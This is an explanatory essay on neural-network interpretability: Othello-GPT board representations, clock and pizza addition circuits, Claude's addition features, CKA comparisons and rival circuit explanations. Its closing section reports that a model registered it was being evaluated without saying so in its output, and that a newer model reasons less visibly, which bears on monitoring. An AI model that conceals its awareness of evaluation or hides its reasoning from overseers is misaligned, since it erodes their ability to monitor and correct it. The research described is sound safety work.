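The best-known use of both methods is a study of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which start occupied. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A square can change colour many times in a game, so a player cannot tell who holds it by looking up who moved there.

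Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT only to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of moves, each written as a code for one of the 60 playable squares. Nothing in the codes indicated that C4 is next to B4, or even that there is a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the same network before training.

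To find out whether the network had memorised games, they retrained it without any game that began at C5. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The retrained network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time. Like the question about 13 × 12, this test uses cases that are not in the table. Some of the missing board positions can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, and it had never received these sequences.

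Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

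The nonlinear probe did badly on the network with random weights, so it was not simply computing the board from the moves. Training had put information about the board into the network in a form that the probe could read.

For the intervention, the researchers chose one square in each of 1,000 positions and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers partly restored the original board from the earlier moves. The change altered which moves were legal, so they could count the network's errors against the legal moves on the altered board. A network that ignored the edit would have averaged 2.68 errors per position, and Othello-GPT averaged 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that could never arise in legal play, the figures were 2.59 and 0.06.

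The impossible boards are the most persuasive evidence, because no game in the training data could have supplied an answer for them. The activity carries information about the board, the network uses it to choose moves, and an edit can make it misrepresent the board. It therefore meets the conditions for representation described earlier about as well as anything in a network does. The edits also showed which squares mattered for each prediction. These were nearly always the squares that made the move legal in the network trained on random games, but many others mattered too in the network trained on championship games, as they would to a player trying to win.

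### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes had failed, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple linear form. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear form. The network codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white.

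This explains why the first linear probes failed. Suppose one unit is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when the two units have the same sign and white when they differ, so its colour is their product. A linear probe can add the units but not multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about half of the 47 per cent of squares that are occupied, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probes on trained networks had error rates close to this.

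Once we know whose turn it is, the two descriptions contain the same information in different formats. Researchers looking for one format had nearly concluded that no simple format existed. Using the other format, the 2023 study could change the network's moves by adding and subtracting fixed lists of numbers.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, so its result does not depend on one small network. It reports up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching what the models had learned to positions on the board, without using labelled pairs.

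### Local rules

Researchers later questioned how the network uses the board. The 2023 study had found hints that several separate mechanisms might predict legal moves near the end of a game. In 2024 a group of researchers on the forum LessWrong called Othello-GPT's method a bag of heuristics. They found units that seemed to follow very narrow rules. One unit, for example, seemed to update a few squares in a row when someone had just played at A4 and B4 and C4 were occupied.

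Othello's own rule breaks down into local patterns. A move to a square is legal if, in at least one direction from that square, an unbroken run of the opponent's discs ends at one of the player's own. There are only 960 such patterns across all playable squares, directions and run lengths. A network that checked all 960 would find every legal move in every position, so nobody could tell it from a network with one general rule by its moves, unless they tested both on a larger board. Either network would need information about the current board, which a table of past games would not provide. The edits therefore support the claim that Othello-GPT stores the board, but they do not show what process reads it.

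Li and colleagues edited a network while it was doing the task it had learned. Vafa and colleagues briefly retrained Othello transformers on new tasks, and found that they often gave different answers for identical boards. Both results could occur if a network used the board only to find legal moves, just as the rat in Evans's example uses what it knows for a single purpose.

### Adding on a circle

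Arithmetic is a better test of whether researchers can find the process as well as the stored information, because there are several known ways to add. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 whenever the total reached 113 or more. Hours on a clock work the same way, with 12 in place of 113. The network trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

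At first it got the training pairs right and the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After much more training it got the others right too. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that it had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle. It combined the angles for the two numbers, a and b, with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

A full turn brings an angle back to where it began, so the subtraction of 113 happens automatically. The network used several such circles at once, each with a different speed of rotation.

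They also measured how much the network relied on this method at each stage of training. The method began to form well before the network's answers to new pairs improved, while memorised answers still dominated. The network lost the memorised answers later. A generalization test given while the method was forming would have suggested that the network had only a table, so behaviour can make a network seem to contain less structure than it does.

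Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that small changes in a network's design could lead it to a different method. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it starts by averaging the two points. On a clock face, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. In general, the average of points at angles a and b lies on the line through the centre at angle (a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is

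|cos((a − b)/2)|

1 and 7 are opposite each other on this circle, so their average is the centre, which gives no information about their sum. A Pizza network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs. In a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, how strongly the output favours the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

Both kinds of network can give the right answer every time, and a probe for a circle would succeed on both. In this case, researchers were able to tell them apart, but only by examining how the networks combined the numbers.

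Researchers can also check an explanation of how a network works by copying the mechanism into another network. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and worked out its method. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network on a set of questions, 80 per cent of which were subtractions. The larger network used the transplanted parts for both addition and subtraction.

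### An addition table in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds numbers such as 36 and 59. Nobody designed the model to do arithmetic in any particular way. Single units in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million units called features. Few features are active on any one input, and many respond to something that a person can name. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activity in the original model.

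Researchers found that the network computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. On one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough total of 92 is enough to pick out 95 rather than 85 or 105.

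Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature and say the model has memorised the addition table for single digits. A complete table of sums for numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries. A table of last digits needs 100, or 55 if the order doesn't matter. The feature for 6 and 9 responds to both orders, so it contributes to 200 of the 10,000 sums. The model combines a small table with a procedure for using it on larger numbers, as a person does in long multiplication on paper.

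The same feature was active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a list of academic references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Another was a table of astronomical observations, where the feature was active at an observation that began at minute 6. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one should end at about minute 45.

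In the main intervention, which used the journal example, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Davies's test for a shared component requires this kind of evidence. If the model had memorised each sum and each citation separately, changing a feature it uses for sums should not have affected a date.

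The interventions do not show in detail how the model gets from the two digits to 5. A feature that responds to 6 and 9 might be a stored entry, or it might summarise a calculation that the researchers did not trace. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found what looks like a calculation in three other language models. These models represent numbers on a helix, coiled like a spring, and add by a version of the Clock. If the coil makes one turn for every ten numbers, then 6 is six-tenths of a turn and 9 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, and the extra half turn corresponds to 5. Someone who recorded only the digit pairs and the last digits of their sums would end up with an addition table. The two groups of researchers used different methods on different models, so their results do not show whether Claude adds differently from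 these models or whether the groups described similar mechanisms in different ways.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced how it reached 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the schoolbook method. Claude was right that 6 + 9 mattered, but the traced features included no carrying, because the rough total makes it unnecessary. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. According to Barrouillet and Thevenot's theory, adults who say they just remember 3 + 2 are also wrong about how they get the answer.

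### Equal accuracy, different activity

These cases suggest that researchers can find the stored structure by looking inside a network. But two networks with the same scores may differ inside, and it is not always clear what the difference means. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

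In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points. Mutlu compared their internal activity at that stage with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It takes every pair of images, asks how alike one network's internal states are for the two, and checks whether the other network has the same pattern of likenesses. The result is 1 if the patterns match perfectly. Mutlu averaged it over two layers and subtracted the average from 1:

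history score = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2

The mean score for the matched pairs was 0.139, where zero would mean perfect agreement. The disagreement persisted with more training, and in a separate run with five pairs the mean score was 0.190 after 50,000 further updates. The disagreement also appeared when both networks learned all ten digits from the start and differed only in whether they saw upright or rotated images first.

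The score shows that the order of training left a trace in the activity, but it doesn't show that the networks use different methods. Suppose a layer has two units that vary independently and by the same amount. Another network is identical except that its second unit is always twice as active, and the next layer gives that unit half the weight. The two networks perform the same calculation and give the same answer to every input. Yet their CKA is

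(1 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(1² + 4²)) = 5/√34 ≈ 0.86

which gives a score of about 0.14 for that layer, almost exactly Mutlu's average. A high CKA would not prove that two networks work alike either, since it compares activity and ignores how later layers use it.

As a check, Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear probes to read the digit from each network's activity. The probes' average accuracy differed between the networks by only 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled examples of each digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. Both networks therefore carried the information about the digits, but it was a little easier to learn from one than from the other, which suggests that its form differed slightly.

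The networks' behaviour also matched less closely than their accuracy suggests. After 10,000 updates, the two groups were right about 98.6 and 98.5 per cent of the time, and paired networks disagreed on 2.74 per cent of images. If all these figures come from the same images, that is close to the maximum of 2.9 per cent, because two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong. The networks in a pair therefore made about the same number of mistakes but rarely the same ones. Mutlu's networks did not mimic each other perfectly, and an experimenter could have distinguished the two networks in most pairs by their answers alone.

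### Too many explanations for one network

Comparing networks is one difficulty. A harder one arises when a researcher has a single network, knows every weight in it, and finds that several explanations fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned a function called XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build this function from simpler steps, for example:

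- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Interpretability researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task without the rest. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible part of a network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a simple logical step, such as "or", consistent with the unit's activity. Each circuit had an average of 536 such interpretations.

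Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse strategy, which starts with an algorithm and uses swaps to look for its steps in the network. In the first formula, when both inputs are 0, "A or B" is 0 and the output is 0. Replacing the value of "A or B" with 1, its value for the inputs 1 and 0, changes the output to 1. If a group of units in the network plays the role of "A or B", copying those units' activity from one run into another should change the network's output as the formula predicts. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

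The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network in these experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four functions.

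Anderson's theorem concerns models that predict the same behaviour when we can't see inside the system. We can inspect every part of a neural network, and the remaining question is which simplified description, if any, should be called the network's algorithm.

Some of the 85 circuits may not be rival explanations of how the network computes XOR. A circuit that can compute XOR when everything else is removed may be only one contributor in the intact network, just as a person can live with either kidney alone but normally uses both to filter her blood. This argument doesn't apply to the swaps, because the researchers performed them in the whole network and two different algorithms passed.

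Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. They mention a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, so that the network gives the predicted output by a route it does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found this way still supports prediction and control. This is Friedman's defence of the billiard player applied to the inside of a network. It is a reasonable standard for an engineer, but it gives up the claim that the network works as described.

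A second response is to choose the simplest explanation, but in these experiments simplicity did not narrow the choice to one. A third is to set a stricter standard for explanations. An explanation might have to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out, or it might have to pass several different kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues favour this approach, though they doubt it will always lead to one answer. They accept that tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why.

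The problem also affects some claims more than others. Many different explanations of how Othello-GPT finds legal moves can all include the use of a board. But if researchers want to know which steps it follows, Méloux's results are a reason to test rival algorithms with the same interventions before accepting any of them.

### How complete the explanations are

Researchers have explained only parts of large models. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model's features got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to vaguely religious text or to text with no obvious connection.

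By the end of 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards practical problems on which they could measure progress. Nanda had led the work on modular addition, which remains one of the most complete explanations of any trained network.

Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units, and that poor tools and older designs caused much of the confusion. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of what he calls neuron poles have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but objects to how people compared the figure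 with an earlier one of 1.7 per cent, because the two measured different things. If Cammarata is right, researchers will find it much easier to choose the parts of an explanation, but they will still have to show how the parts work together and whether a rival account of the same parts would do as well.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to safety research that could be useful within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it does.

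One newer tool translates internal activity into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a pattern of activity and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. If the second model can rebuild the pattern accurately, the description must preserve much of the information in it. But training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a description, like a probe, can include information the model never uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, though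 Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
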